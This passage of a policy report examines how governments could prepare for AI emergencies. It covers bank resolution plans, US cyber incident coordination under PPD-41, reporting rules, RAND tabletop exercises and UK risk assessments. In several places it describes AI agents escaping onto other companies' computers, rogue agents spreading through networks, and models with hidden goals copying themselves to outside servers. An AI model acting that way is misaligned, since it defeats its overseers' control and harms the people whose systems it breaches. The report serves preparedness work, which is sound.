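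The bank failures of March 2023 tested this planning, with disappointing results. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and tried to withdraw about $100 billion more the next day. The bank had $209 billion in assets, and its parent company was exempt from filing a living will because a 2018 law had raised the general threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion. The bank itself had filed a separate, narrower plan with the FDIC only three months earlier, but officials still improvised much of the rescue over a weekend. They guaranteed every deposit, including those above the insurance limit, and the Fed used section 13(3) to open a new lending programme for other banks.

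Switzerland had a full resolution plan for Credit Suisse, one of the world's most important banks. On 19 March 2023 the authorities set the plan aside because they feared that using it would frighten markets further. They arranged a takeover by UBS instead, and changed the law by emergency decree so that shareholders could not vote on the deal.

In both the United States and Switzerland, officials under pressure preferred a rescue to letting banks fail as planned. That does not prove that living wills are worthless. The largest American banks, whose plans get the most scrutiny, did not fail, and having a plan may also have given the Swiss authorities more leverage in negotiations.

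AI developers could write similar plans for shutting down a model or rolling back to an earlier one. A willing company can easily shut down its models, as Anthropic showed in June 2026, but Anthropic's customers then had to manage without them. A useful plan would name the older model that hospitals or banks should switch to, and the developer would test the changeover regularly.

If the model had been used in research, the plan would also have to cover the work it had already done, because going back to the previous model would not remove faulty code or training data that the newer one had produced. The developer would need records of what the newer model had changed. If agents had escaped onto other companies' computers, as OpenAI's did in July, the developer would also need a way to find them.

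An AI developer's plan would probably be optimistic if nobody outside the company could reject it. No US agency can reject such a plan the way the Fed and the FDIC can reject a bank's living will. Officials would also need to join the rehearsals, because they may be the ones who are afraid to act.

### Chatham House's comparison of three crises

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House study by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), examines why some crises lead to lasting international rules. It compares the 2007–08 financial crisis with COVID-19 and WannaCry, a ransomware attack of May 2017 that hit more than 200,000 computers in a day. The study concludes that crises speed up the use of existing institutions but "rarely create them from scratch". In 2008 governments worked through central banks, finance ministries and the G20, and turned an existing forum of regulators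 into the stronger Financial Stability Board. WannaCry led to reforms within the UK but few international ones, because no international body had jurisdiction or a procedure ready.

Wilkinson and colleagues credit the success of the 2008 crisis response to four conditions: all the major economies suffered, institutions already existed, people understood the causes, and a few bodies had the authority to act. Three cases are a small basis for four conditions, and people understood the causes in 2008 less well than this account suggests. Swagel writes that the Treasury did not foresee that Lehman's failure would cause a run on money market funds. A capability leap would probably not meet the first condition, since the country whose company made it might gain an advantage while others faced the danger.

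Their proposals for AI include:

- draft international agreements with a fixed core and optional parts that governments can choose to suit the crisis;
- formal crisis duties, and the money to carry them out, for bodies such as AISI;
- joint rapid-response teams from allied countries' AI institutes;
- national powers to demand data and impose temporary restrictions, subject to the courts.

The joint teams look the most practical, because the institutes already test models together, though export controls like those of June could shut out the foreign members. The evidence for draft agreements is weaker. Wilkinson and colleagues point to a 2016 deal on refrigerant gases, which governments reached faster because a text had existed for years. But that deal dealt with a slow environmental problem, and governments could wait until they agreed.

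### Why finance was easier

Central banks began the crisis with money, data, staff and legal authority over banks. The Fed could lend billions of dollars in a day, and a bank running out of cash badly wanted the loan. Money can pay for software repairs, but it gives officials little influence over a rich AI developer that wants to keep using its model.

Bank supervisors also had years of accounts and examiners who knew the firms, but they could still be badly wrong. In July 2008 the regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac said that both had enough capital. In August a Morgan Stanley team brought in by the Treasury concluded that both looked deeply insolvent. Swagel recalls that the regulator's examiners took some time to accept this. AI officials have far less data. A permanent inspector at a developer might be just as slow to see that a familiar company had changed,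 so occasional checks by outsiders would help.

Officials had much weaker legal authority over financial firms that were not banks, such as Lehman and AIG. Brookings (2018) explains that they had fewer tools for dealing with the failure of such a firm, although it could threaten the system as much as a large bank's failure. A frontier developer today is in a similar position, because many others depend on its systems and no regulator can take control of it.

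## Could cyber incident plans be used for AI emergencies?

Both of the big AI surprises of 2026 involved hacking, and the US already had a procedure for serious cyber incidents. President Obama created it in July 2016 with Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41). Unlike the Treasury's 2008 plan, officials could use it without a vote in Congress, because it only organises powers that agencies already have. There is no public sign that a later president has replaced it.

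### Who does what

The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) defines a cyber incident as an event that actually or imminently endangers computers, networks or the information on them. An incident is "significant" if it is likely to do demonstrable harm to, for example, national security, the economy or public health. Agencies work on three tasks at once:

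- *Threat response*: the FBI investigates, works out who is responsible and looks for ways to stop them.
- *Asset response*: the Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, helps victims repair their systems and finds out who else is at risk.
- *Intelligence support*: the Office of the Director of National Intelligence shares what the agencies know and identifies what they don't.

During a cyber incident, a private victim manages its own business, and officials generally let it decide how to inform the public and other affected companies. This is reasonable for a bank robbed by criminals, but less so for an AI developer whose own agents carried out the attack.

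Significant incidents bring in two further bodies. The Cyber Response Group, based at the White House, coordinates policy. A Cyber Unified Coordination Group (UCG) coordinates the agencies' practical work and exists only for the length of the incident. It can start in three ways:

1. The Cyber Response Group or a senior committee of the National Security Council orders it.
2. Two or more agencies that normally take part in the Cyber Response Group ask for it.
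3. A significant incident hits infrastructure that officials have already identified as capable of causing a regional or national catastrophe.

The second route is useful because agencies don't have to wait for the president. In July 2026, the FBI and CISA could have asked for a group over the Hugging Face break-in if they had judged the incident significant. They have not announced any such request.

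A Unified Coordination Group has no powers of its own, and each agency keeps control of its staff and equipment. When a group disbands, officials have 30 days to report on how it performed, according to the White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016).

### How it worked for SolarWinds

In 2020, Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in software updates from SolarWinds, whose products manage computer networks. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates. The hackers then broke further into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

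| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Customers start installing the infected updates |
| 8 December 2020 | The security company FireEye announces that hackers have broken into its systems |
| 13 December | FireEye traces the attack to SolarWinds, and CISA orders civilian agencies to disconnect the software |
| 16 December | The FBI, CISA and the intelligence director's office announce a UCG |
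| 5 January 2021 | The group says the hackers are probably Russian |
| 15 April | The US formally blames Russia's foreign intelligence service |
| 19 April | The White House stands the group down |

Coordination was quick once officials knew about the attack. The group started work within eight days of FireEye's first announcement and named a likely culprit less than three weeks later. But federal agencies had missed the intruders for about nine months, and FireEye, a private victim, found them. Hugging Face also discovered the intrusion into its own systems in 2026.

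Leadership was weaker, because each of the three agencies led its own task and nobody was visibly in charge of the whole response. In February 2021 the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee complained about this, and the White House replied that Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, was leading the response. An AI emergency would probably cause the same confusion, since even more agencies could claim to lead.

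The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the response in January 2022. It found that a central forum had improved coordination and that working with private companies had made the response more efficient. But agencies were slow to share information with one another, and some had not kept the logs that investigators needed. Logs would matter at least as much after an AI incident, because investigators would have to reconstruct what thousands of AI agents had done.

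President Biden also wanted an independent review, so in 2021 he ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled on the bodies that investigate air crashes. He told it to start with SolarWinds, but it studied a different flaw. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. Ten months later, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, recommended a mechanism for reviewing AI incidents. PPD-41 still provides for a 30-day report by the participants themselves, but only if someone forms a UCG.

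### An ageing plan

The directive also required a National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which the government published in 2016. CISA released a draft replacement for public comment in December 2024 but has apparently not published a final version.

CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) describes a flexible framework rather than a step-by-step manual. The plan divides the work into detection, when officials confirm an incident and judge how serious it is, and response, when they contain the damage and pursue those responsible. The plan is voluntary for everyone outside the federal government.

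Other parts of the system have weakened. CSC 2.0's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), which tracks reforms recommended by a congressional cybersecurity commission, found that nearly a quarter of those that had been fully implemented no longer were. The causes it cites include cuts and a lack of stable leadership.

CISA shows some signs of recovery. In September 2026 it was preparing to hire roughly 250 people to replace some of the staff it had lost, and to set up a new structure for coordinating with industry (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). In November it gave its staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*). Better-prepared staff could make up for some of the old plan's faults, but companies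 and state governments cannot rehearse with guidance written for CISA's own employees.

### The reporting law that is still waiting

Under CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, federal civilian agencies must report a cyber incident to CISA within an hour of identifying it, and CISA then has another hour to reply with a risk rating. As of 10 November 2026, nobody else had to report to CISA, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

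Congress tried to change this in March 2022 with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Operators of critical infrastructure will have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. But these duties start only when CISA's rule takes effect. CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and two later targets. The rule went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still there in November.

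The 2024 draft of the US cyber incident reporting rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to an estimate in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026). It covers most organisations above small-business size in 16 sectors, including information technology, so the largest AI developers would probably have to report attacks on their systems. CISA could subpoena an organisation that did not report an attack. The final rule may be narrower because many companies asked for that. Its text was not public when Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* appeared in October.

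CIRCIA would help most with cases like the July break-in and would do little about a leap that has caused no incident. Even if one of the AI reporting bills now in Congress passed in January, companies might not have to file reports until 2031 if its detailed rules took as long as CIRCIA's.

### Attempts to extend the system to AI

CISA began adapting its methods to AI before Mythos Preview existed. Its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which brings companies and agencies together to plan for attacks, ran two tabletop exercises on AI security in 2024 with about 150 participants in all. The exercises led to the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025. It sets out what companies should include if they choose to tell CISA about an attack on an AI system or a flaw in one, and how CISA would pass that information on to others.

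The playbook relies on companies' willingness to share information, which depends partly on a 2015 law that shields them from lawsuits when they share cyber threat information. In November 2026, associations of infrastructure operators urged Congress to renew the law for ten years and said AI threats made renewal urgent (Geller (2026), in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

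President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that CISA revise its general incident-response playbooks to cover AI. The revised playbooks would require an agency's head of information security to consult its chief AI officer and CAISI. The plan also proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which companies and agencies could warn each other. CNAS supported both ideas but called the plan a high-level blueprint that left open who had the authority to carry it out. CNAS wanted AI companies to help write the playbooks and to have seats in the new centre.

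CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that the Department of Homeland Security was the natural leader for AI emergencies because it already coordinates with the agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector. CSET added that the department would need more AI expertise. The argument is strongest for an attack that spreads from power to hospitals to banks, and weaker for assessing an unreleased model, because the department has little experience with such assessments.

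The Treasury's new clearinghouse for software flaws complicates this division of labour. The National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA are the Treasury's partners in it, according to the Congressional Research Service. During an incident, PPD-41 already puts CISA's department in charge of finding out who else is exposed to a flaw. If a model found thousands of flaws in a week, a hospital might hear from the Treasury, CISA or both. Officials would need to have agreed beforehand whose list of urgent repairs came first.

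### How would a new attack capability score?

The US government grades cyber incidents on a scale from 0 to 5. The responses in the table come from the 2024 draft plan.

| Level | Meaning, in short | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 Baseline | Harm is highly unlikely, or the report is unsubstantiated | Ordinary handling |
| 1 Low | Harm is unlikely | Ordinary handling |
| 2 Medium | The incident may affect safety, security or the economy | Possibly some of the coordinating bodies |
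| 3 High | A demonstrable effect is likely | Usually the full plan, and possibly a UCG |
| 4 Severe | A significant effect is likely | As for level 3 |
| 5 Emergency | An imminent threat to wide-scale critical services, stable government or American lives | As for level 3 |

Suppose a developer tells CISA that its unreleased model can break into the control systems of most American water utilities. Nobody has used the model in an attack.

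CISA scores cyber incidents on eight attributes. Four describe the damage to the victim: the effect on its services, the information lost, how hard recovery will be, and how far into the network the intruders got. Two describe the attackers and what they did. The last two describe how much other sectors depend on the victim and what the country would suffer if the victim lost all service. A weighted average of the eight gives a score from 0 to 100, according to the Cyber Policy Portal, a database of national cyber policies.

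The model has no victim and no attacker, so it should score zero on the first six of the eight attributes. Officials might stretch the last two by treating the water utilities as victims. If all eight attributes had equal weight, a simplification made up for this example, full marks on those two would give the model 25 out of 100. It would probably be rated level 0 or 1.

Officials who used the definitions instead of the arithmetic could reach a different answer. A model that can break into water systems "may" affect public safety, which suggests level 2. If officials expected criminals to have a similar model within weeks, they could argue that harm was likely and choose level 3. Readers can reach different levels because PPD-41 gave no standard way to place an incident on the scale, as CISSM's *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019) pointed out.

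PPD-41 can also apply when there is no victim, because it allows a vulnerability that someone could exploit to count as a cyber incident. The model itself might not qualify, but the flaws it had found in the utilities' software would, so CISA could open a case for those flaws on the first day.

If officials settled on level 3 and formed a UCG, CISA and the Environmental Protection Agency, which is responsible for the water sector, could warn utilities and help them install repairs. Intelligence agencies could check whether foreign models had the same ability. The FBI would have nobody to investigate, and nobody in the group could use PPD-41 to make the developer keep withholding the model during the repairs. The Commerce Department, which has a seat on the Cyber Response Group, could raise the possibility of export controls, though there are legal doubts about them.

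### Did AI cause it?

Officials may not know at first whether AI is involved in a disruption. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or a link between the outages. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

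Yet AI may have contributed indirectly to at least one of them, the NSA's outage. Organisations are rushing to fix flaws that AI models have found, and rushed fixes can break things. The director of national intelligence blamed the outage on such fixes. An investigator who checked only whether an AI system had attacked the NSA would have correctly found that none had, but would have missed this connection.

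The existing system works fairly well despite this uncertainty early in an incident. CISA moved the analysis of causes to the end of its process so that agencies would report sooner, and responders can restore a service before they know why it failed. PPD-41's definition of a cyber incident does not require malice, so an accident can qualify.

Officials need to identify the cause quickly when the right response depends on it. If AI agents are still attacking, officials need to find the developer or the data centre running them. If hurried repairs are to blame, they should tell everyone to slow down, which would be the wrong advice during an attack. In July 2026, about a week passed between Hugging Face stopping the intruder and its first conversation with OpenAI. Developers could shorten such a delay considerably if they could quickly search their own logs for a victim's network address.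 On 9 November, CISA announced a new reporting form that includes questions on whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider. An AI agent could use the first three, so those answers alone would not show that one was involved.

### The European blueprint

The EU adopted a new blueprint for cyber crises in June 2025. Under it, national response teams share technical information, a network of senior cyber officials called EU-CyCLONe coordinates operations, and ministers in the Council take political decisions. National governments remain responsible for their own responses, so no EU official has the FBI's or CISA's role.

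The EU is ahead on reporting, as its NIS2 directive on network security requires important organisations to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notice within 72 hours. But the EU calls an incident "large-scale" only if it overwhelms one country's ability to respond or has a significant impact on at least two, so a model with new attack skills would not qualify if it had not yet harmed anyone.

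### What would carry over?

The American system would be useful for a leap in hacking ability. Its roles are clear, two agencies can start a coordination group by themselves, and the sector agencies already deal with the hospitals, utilities and banks that would need to make repairs. Its main fault is that it requires an incident to trigger a response. A president could fix this by amending the directive so that a new capability could also trigger one.

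The developer and the government's AI testers would also need places in the group. CAISI can now take part only indirectly, through the Commerce Department. The 2024 draft allows members from outside the federal government in "limited circumstances". The White House has invited private companies into such a group before, in March 2021, to deal with flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software.

Much less of the draft plan would carry over to biology. A model that can help someone design a virus does not endanger any computer, so it falls outside the definition of a cyber incident. If a terrorist used it, the plan would apply only to the cyber part of the emergency, if there was one. The health department is not listed as a usual participant in the Cyber Response Group, although it joins a UCG when an incident affects hospitals. The FBI could investigate the plot and health officials could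 treat the sick, but none of the plan's tasks would include finding out what else the model could do.

The January 2027 research model fits even worse. It has damaged no network, and there is no attacker to pursue. Of the three tasks, only intelligence support would apply, because it includes analysing trends and finding gaps in what the government knows. If a foreign state stole the model's weights, the theft would be a familiar kind of cyber incident, and the FBI, CISA and the intelligence agencies would know their roles. But they would still have no procedure for deciding whether the developer should be using the model.

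## What have exercises and readiness reviews found?

US officials have no procedure for responding to a powerful AI model that has not harmed anyone, but some have talked through AI crises in tabletop exercises. RAND, a non-profit US research organisation, runs a series of these exercises called "Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. RAND's reports on three of the scenarios cover 20 runs.

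### How the RAND exercises work

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises in which 10 to 16 people play a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. Each session lasts two hours, and players do not prepare for it. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's.

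An expert briefs the players, who discuss options from their fictional staffs and recommend a course of action to the president. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and the players reconsider. RAND's analysts later review the notes to identify which questions the players' decisions depended on, and which capabilities and playbooks the players wished they had.

### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran a scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. It opens with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control, which have spread through networks worldwide and are taking over factories.

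The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China, and if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. The president could hardly prepare to confront China while also cooperating closely with it in the same week. Players identified some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

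The real break-in of July 2026 supports their emphasis on attribution, since Hugging Face could not at first identify its intruder.

In every run, players wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted the government could. They did not know which machines were most at risk, or how to switch off some without switching off all. Once they knew they faced a rogue AI, they wanted to attack it, and their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics.

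Two of the four groups discussed what to ask of the public, but neither reached agreement. Some players wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications networks that any response would depend on, so a government that held a single exercise could easily have missed this problem.

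Players most wanted the ability to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed plan written before the crisis. They also wanted a private channel to Beijing, which the US and China have since taken a first step towards. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once agents had spread as far as the scenario described.

The table adds up RAND's figures on who took part.

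| Run | Current or former US officials | Analysts from RAND and elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 |
| **Total** | **17** | **33** |

Only the fourth run closely resembled a meeting of real officials. In the third, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. A conclusion that all four groups reached therefore deserves more weight than one reached by a single group of researchers.

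### Two Moonshots

Of the three scenarios, Two Moonshots is the closest to a capability leap that has harmed nobody. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of it. Players first hear from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company says its system has passed a performance threshold that it considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

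Much of the players' advice would have sped up American developers. Players often recommended capital investment and looser energy rules, and identified ways to give companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or slow China's. Those who worried more about dangers to humanity would have given up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

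Players also disagreed about how much time they had. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a response so aggressive that it would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. But the urgency and the right response both depended on whether the company's claim was true and what the company meant by AGI, and players wanted the government to be able to judge such claims for itself. Real officials would have the same difficulty judging claims about the January 2027 research model.

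In the scenario, the fictional company asks the government for help, so the scenario doesn't address the earlier problem that a real company might say nothing.

### Viral Uplift

RAND ran its biological scenario ten times, with 119 participants in all. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes the scenario, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus starts a pandemic while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

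Players had to judge whether AI had changed biological threats fundamentally or only made existing ones worse. They also had to decide whether to restrict the models or pursue the people likely to misuse them. Restricting a model could stop many attackers at once, but it would also hinder scientists and companies. Pursuing particular groups avoids that problem, but it works only if intelligence agencies know who they are.

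The players gave top priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. This would be a sound investment even if AI never helped anyone make a virus, because it would also help detect natural outbreaks early. Surveillance can detect a virus once it is spreading, but not whether a model has become able to design one.

### What the games can and cannot show

The games are useful for identifying questions that officials will need answered, and they are cheap enough to repeat with different people, but they cannot show how likely a crisis is. RAND built Robot Insurgency around loss of control because the harm could be very large, although Smith and colleagues accept that it is unclear what form such a crisis would take.

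Players in the games could also ask for fast AI analysis, backup infrastructure and secure communications all at once without paying for them, but a real government would have to decide which to fund first. The games also don't show that any of these capabilities would have worked. RAND plans to address this by giving some players in future games a working means of tracing an attack, to see how much it helps.

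In 14 of the 20 runs, the scenario included mass deaths or a pandemic. Players in those runs did not have to decide whether an unreleased model was an emergency. CISA's two AI exercises in 2024 also addressed a different problem, the security of AI systems.

### A wider method

RAND's analysts study one crisis at a time in depth, whereas in August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues tried to cover many at once, across four types of danger: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Within each type, they varied three yes-or-no features. For example, a cyberattack could be deliberate or accidental, the capability behind it could be held by few actors or many, and humans might or might not approve the decisive step.

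Three such features give eight combinations, so four types could produce 32 scenarios, but the library has 28. Where several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team chose the most severe. They then listed 65 government capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a model or restoring a damaged network.

A rater answers five questions about each capability in each scenario. In the example below, an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers, and the rater assesses the capability to cut off the model's computing power. The answers are invented.

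| Question | Scale | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the scenario create a need for this? | Yes or no | Yes |
| Could a competent government do it in time without specific preparation? | Yes or no | No, because officials do not know which cloud companies to call |
| Would the response fail without it? | Yes or no | Yes |
| How much would it help? | 1 to 3 | 3, if officials act before the model spreads |
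| How much harm would the action itself cause? | 1 to 3 | 2, because other customers lose service |

A government can then apply whatever rule suits its priorities. A cautious government might count the scenarios in which a capability is needed, helps at least partly and does not cause severe harm, and the example passes that test. A government that cared most about avoiding side effects would accept only a harm score of 1, so the example would fail.

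### What the pilot found

Twelve of the 13 capabilities the team rated generally needed advance preparation, including the ability to verify what a model can do and to contain it. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was largest for loss of control, at 62%, and concentration of power, at 57%. It was 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks, where governments can draw on existing institutions.

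Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If each had an independent 90% chance of working, all 12 would work only about 28% of the time.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most of the decision rules. They did much worse when the team counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis by themselves. Mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed model. Coordination is useful in almost every scenario, but it rarely stops a crisis unless someone also has the means to act.

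In the pilot, none of the 13 capabilities was indispensable in a scenario called "Winning the AGI Race". Mengesha and colleagues suggest that either their list has a gap or the problem falls outside emergency response. The second explanation would be awkward for planners, because a race to build AGI could well include the kind of leap they are trying to prepare for.

These figures are all weak evidence because the pilot covered only a fifth of the capabilities and its five authors supplied the ratings themselves. They belonged to an AI governance taskforce, not a panel of emergency managers. Rating all 65 capabilities in all 28 scenarios would take 1,820 assessments, even with one rater for each.

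The method may also overstate how much preparation governments need, because the team prefers severe scenarios and, by convention, raters assume the earlier steps in a response are missing. Containing a model, for example, is much harder if nobody has detected the problem. The ratings also assume a generally competent government, so they do not show what the UK or the US can actually do.

### AI as a chronic risk in the UK

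The UK government divides serious risks into acute ones, which could cause a sudden emergency, and chronic ones, which build up over years. The classified National Security Risk Assessment covers acute risks, and the National Risk Register is its public version. The government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, lists 26 chronic risks, including the use and capability of AI.

In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the government's next risk register would include scenarios in which humans lose control of AI. The Cabinet Office minister replied that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Defence Online (2026) reports that the government added seven risks to the register in July and described AI as speeding up cyberattacks. The additions the Cabinet Office names include attacks on critical infrastructure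 and disruption to data services, but not a leap in AI capability.

The chronic label matters because the UK Government has a lead department plan for every risk in the National Security Risk Assessment, and this commitment does not cover risks that are only on the chronic list. The label suits some effects of AI, such as gradual job losses or falling trust in what people see online, but is poorly suited to a sudden leap like Mythos Preview.

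### The assessment of 23 capabilities

The UK also checks how well it could respond to its worst plausible emergencies. Its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered 23 response capabilities, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). For the first time, a dedicated team challenged the results, with support from the Government Office for Science. This is an improvement on the groupthink that the Covid-19 inquiry criticised.

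The assessment is internal, however, and although the Cabinet Office says it is addressing "systemic findings", it does not describe them, so outsiders cannot tell whether any concern AI. The assessment also measures readiness against set planning assumptions, so its results for AI can only be as good as the AI scenarios behind them. The Cabinet Office is reviewing how it assesses risks, partly to consider several scenarios for each risk, and will introduce changes from 2027.

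### Five futures for 2030

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), prepared with AISI and the technology department, describes five possible futures. They range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at almost every cognitive task from 2029. The report doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, and it leaves out any UK government response so that departments can test their own policies against the scenarios.

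In Take-Off, automated research makes AI improve rapidly, and a partnership between American companies and the US government controls the best systems. The UK and other close intelligence allies get limited access several months after Washington. This delay would badly weaken the strongest part of the British response to Mythos Preview, because AISI could not test a new system until long after it was in use. The leading system also has hidden goals. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but people dismiss the warning signs because of the race with China.

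Even Slow Burn includes a warning for planners. If progress stalls for some years, institutions may be less ready for a later breakthrough.

The document also cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks models can complete about 50% of the time rose from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That 180-fold rise is equivalent to doubling about every three months, compared with the seven months that IFP reported. At the faster rate, task length would grow by about 50% during a 55-day government response, instead of 20%. This rate is unreliable because it is based on only two data points and depends heavily on which model is chosen as the starting point.

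Departments widely used an earlier set of these scenarios. The new document explains how to stress-test a plan against each scenario but does not report the results of any such test.

### What ministers told the Lords

On 16 July 2026 the new security minister, Angela Eagle, defended the UK's system to the House of Lords National Resilience Committee. The chair told her that several witnesses thought the system was strong on response but weak on preparation (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). One witness had proposed a national lead agency for resilience.

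Eagle preferred to leave each risk with the department that knew it best. She argued that a separate emergency body would have to prepare for every risk without specialist knowledge of them. Roger Hargreaves, who runs the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, added that officials would treat resilience as someone else's job if it had a separate structure.

This argument works well for floods or animal disease but is harder to apply to AI, where the danger might be a cyberattack, a virus or an escaped model, and the experts are in AISI and a handful of companies. AI came up at the hearing only as a cause of worse cyberattacks and disinformation. Eagle pointed to AISI's work and urged businesses to get basic security right. OpenAI did not reveal its role in the Hugging Face break-in until five days after the hearing, so neither witness may have known about it.

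Two exchanges could matter more for AI than the direct answers. Lord Oates asked whether other industries could learn from the stress tests that banks must run. Eagle agreed that they could, but said the government wanted to keep cyber security voluntary for now. Hargreaves said a review of the Civil Contingencies Act, due in 2027, was considering whether ministers should be able to act when a company's decisions make sense for the company but could cause an emergency. He did not mention AI developers, but a company that keeps using a dangerous model in-house would fit his description.

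Another parliamentary committee was less confident than Eagle about who was in charge. In its report on the National Security Strategy, the committee found "a distinct lack of clarity" about which departments were responsible for which parts of national security. It also doubted that the Cabinet Office's oversight was strong enough.

### Where the reviews agree

The best-supported finding is that governments should settle roles before a crisis. RAND's players wanted a plan in advance, coordination ranked high in the pilot, and the Crimson Contagion pandemic exercise also supported this. Eagle's argument concerns which body should lead, and the UK's system depends on naming a lead body. Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for working out what the UK would need across departments in an AI crisis.

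Players in both Robot Insurgency and Two Moonshots wanted fast technical analysis, and AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview showed that such analysis is useful.

Two stronger claims rest on the judgement of think tanks and independent researchers: that governments could improvise almost none of the response, and that they are least prepared for loss of control. RAND's players and the pilot's raters reached similar views, but not independently. Mengesha and colleagues drew some of their capabilities from an earlier RAND plan for loss of control, and two of that plan's authors also worked on Robot Insurgency. Both teams also chose to start from severe scenarios.

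The UK could test these claims with tools it already has. Officials could examine how each of the 23 capabilities in their national assessment would perform in the first month of Take-Off, and publish as much of the answer as security allows.

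## Which preparedness offices and playbooks have been proposed?

Exercises and reviews suggest that governments should define roles before an AI crisis, but they don't specify who should hold them. Only the earliest of the six main proposals calls for a new permanent office. In it, Wasil and colleagues (2024) urged the US government to create a unit that would prepare for AI emergencies and alert the president's advisers when one began.

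Three American think tanks would build on CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. CNAS (2025) would make it the federal lead on AI risks. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes 23 recommendations in response to a letter in which over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked for the means to "pace" automated AI research. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, which is close to President Trump, concentrates on hiring, government use of AI, and foresight.

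The other two proposals would not create a permanent office. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, recommends steps for governments and developers to share. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the EU write a preparedness plan before it commits to large policies. RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, produced that report jointly.

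| Proposal | Home | What it would watch | What it could order | Staff | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | A new federal office, location left open | Dangerous capabilities at AI companies | Nothing; it would warn and plan | Experts in AI, risk, emergencies and defence | Not given |
| Somani and colleagues | Developers, AI institutes and ministries | Signs that a model is escaping control | Possibly compulsory reports | No central team | No office to fund |
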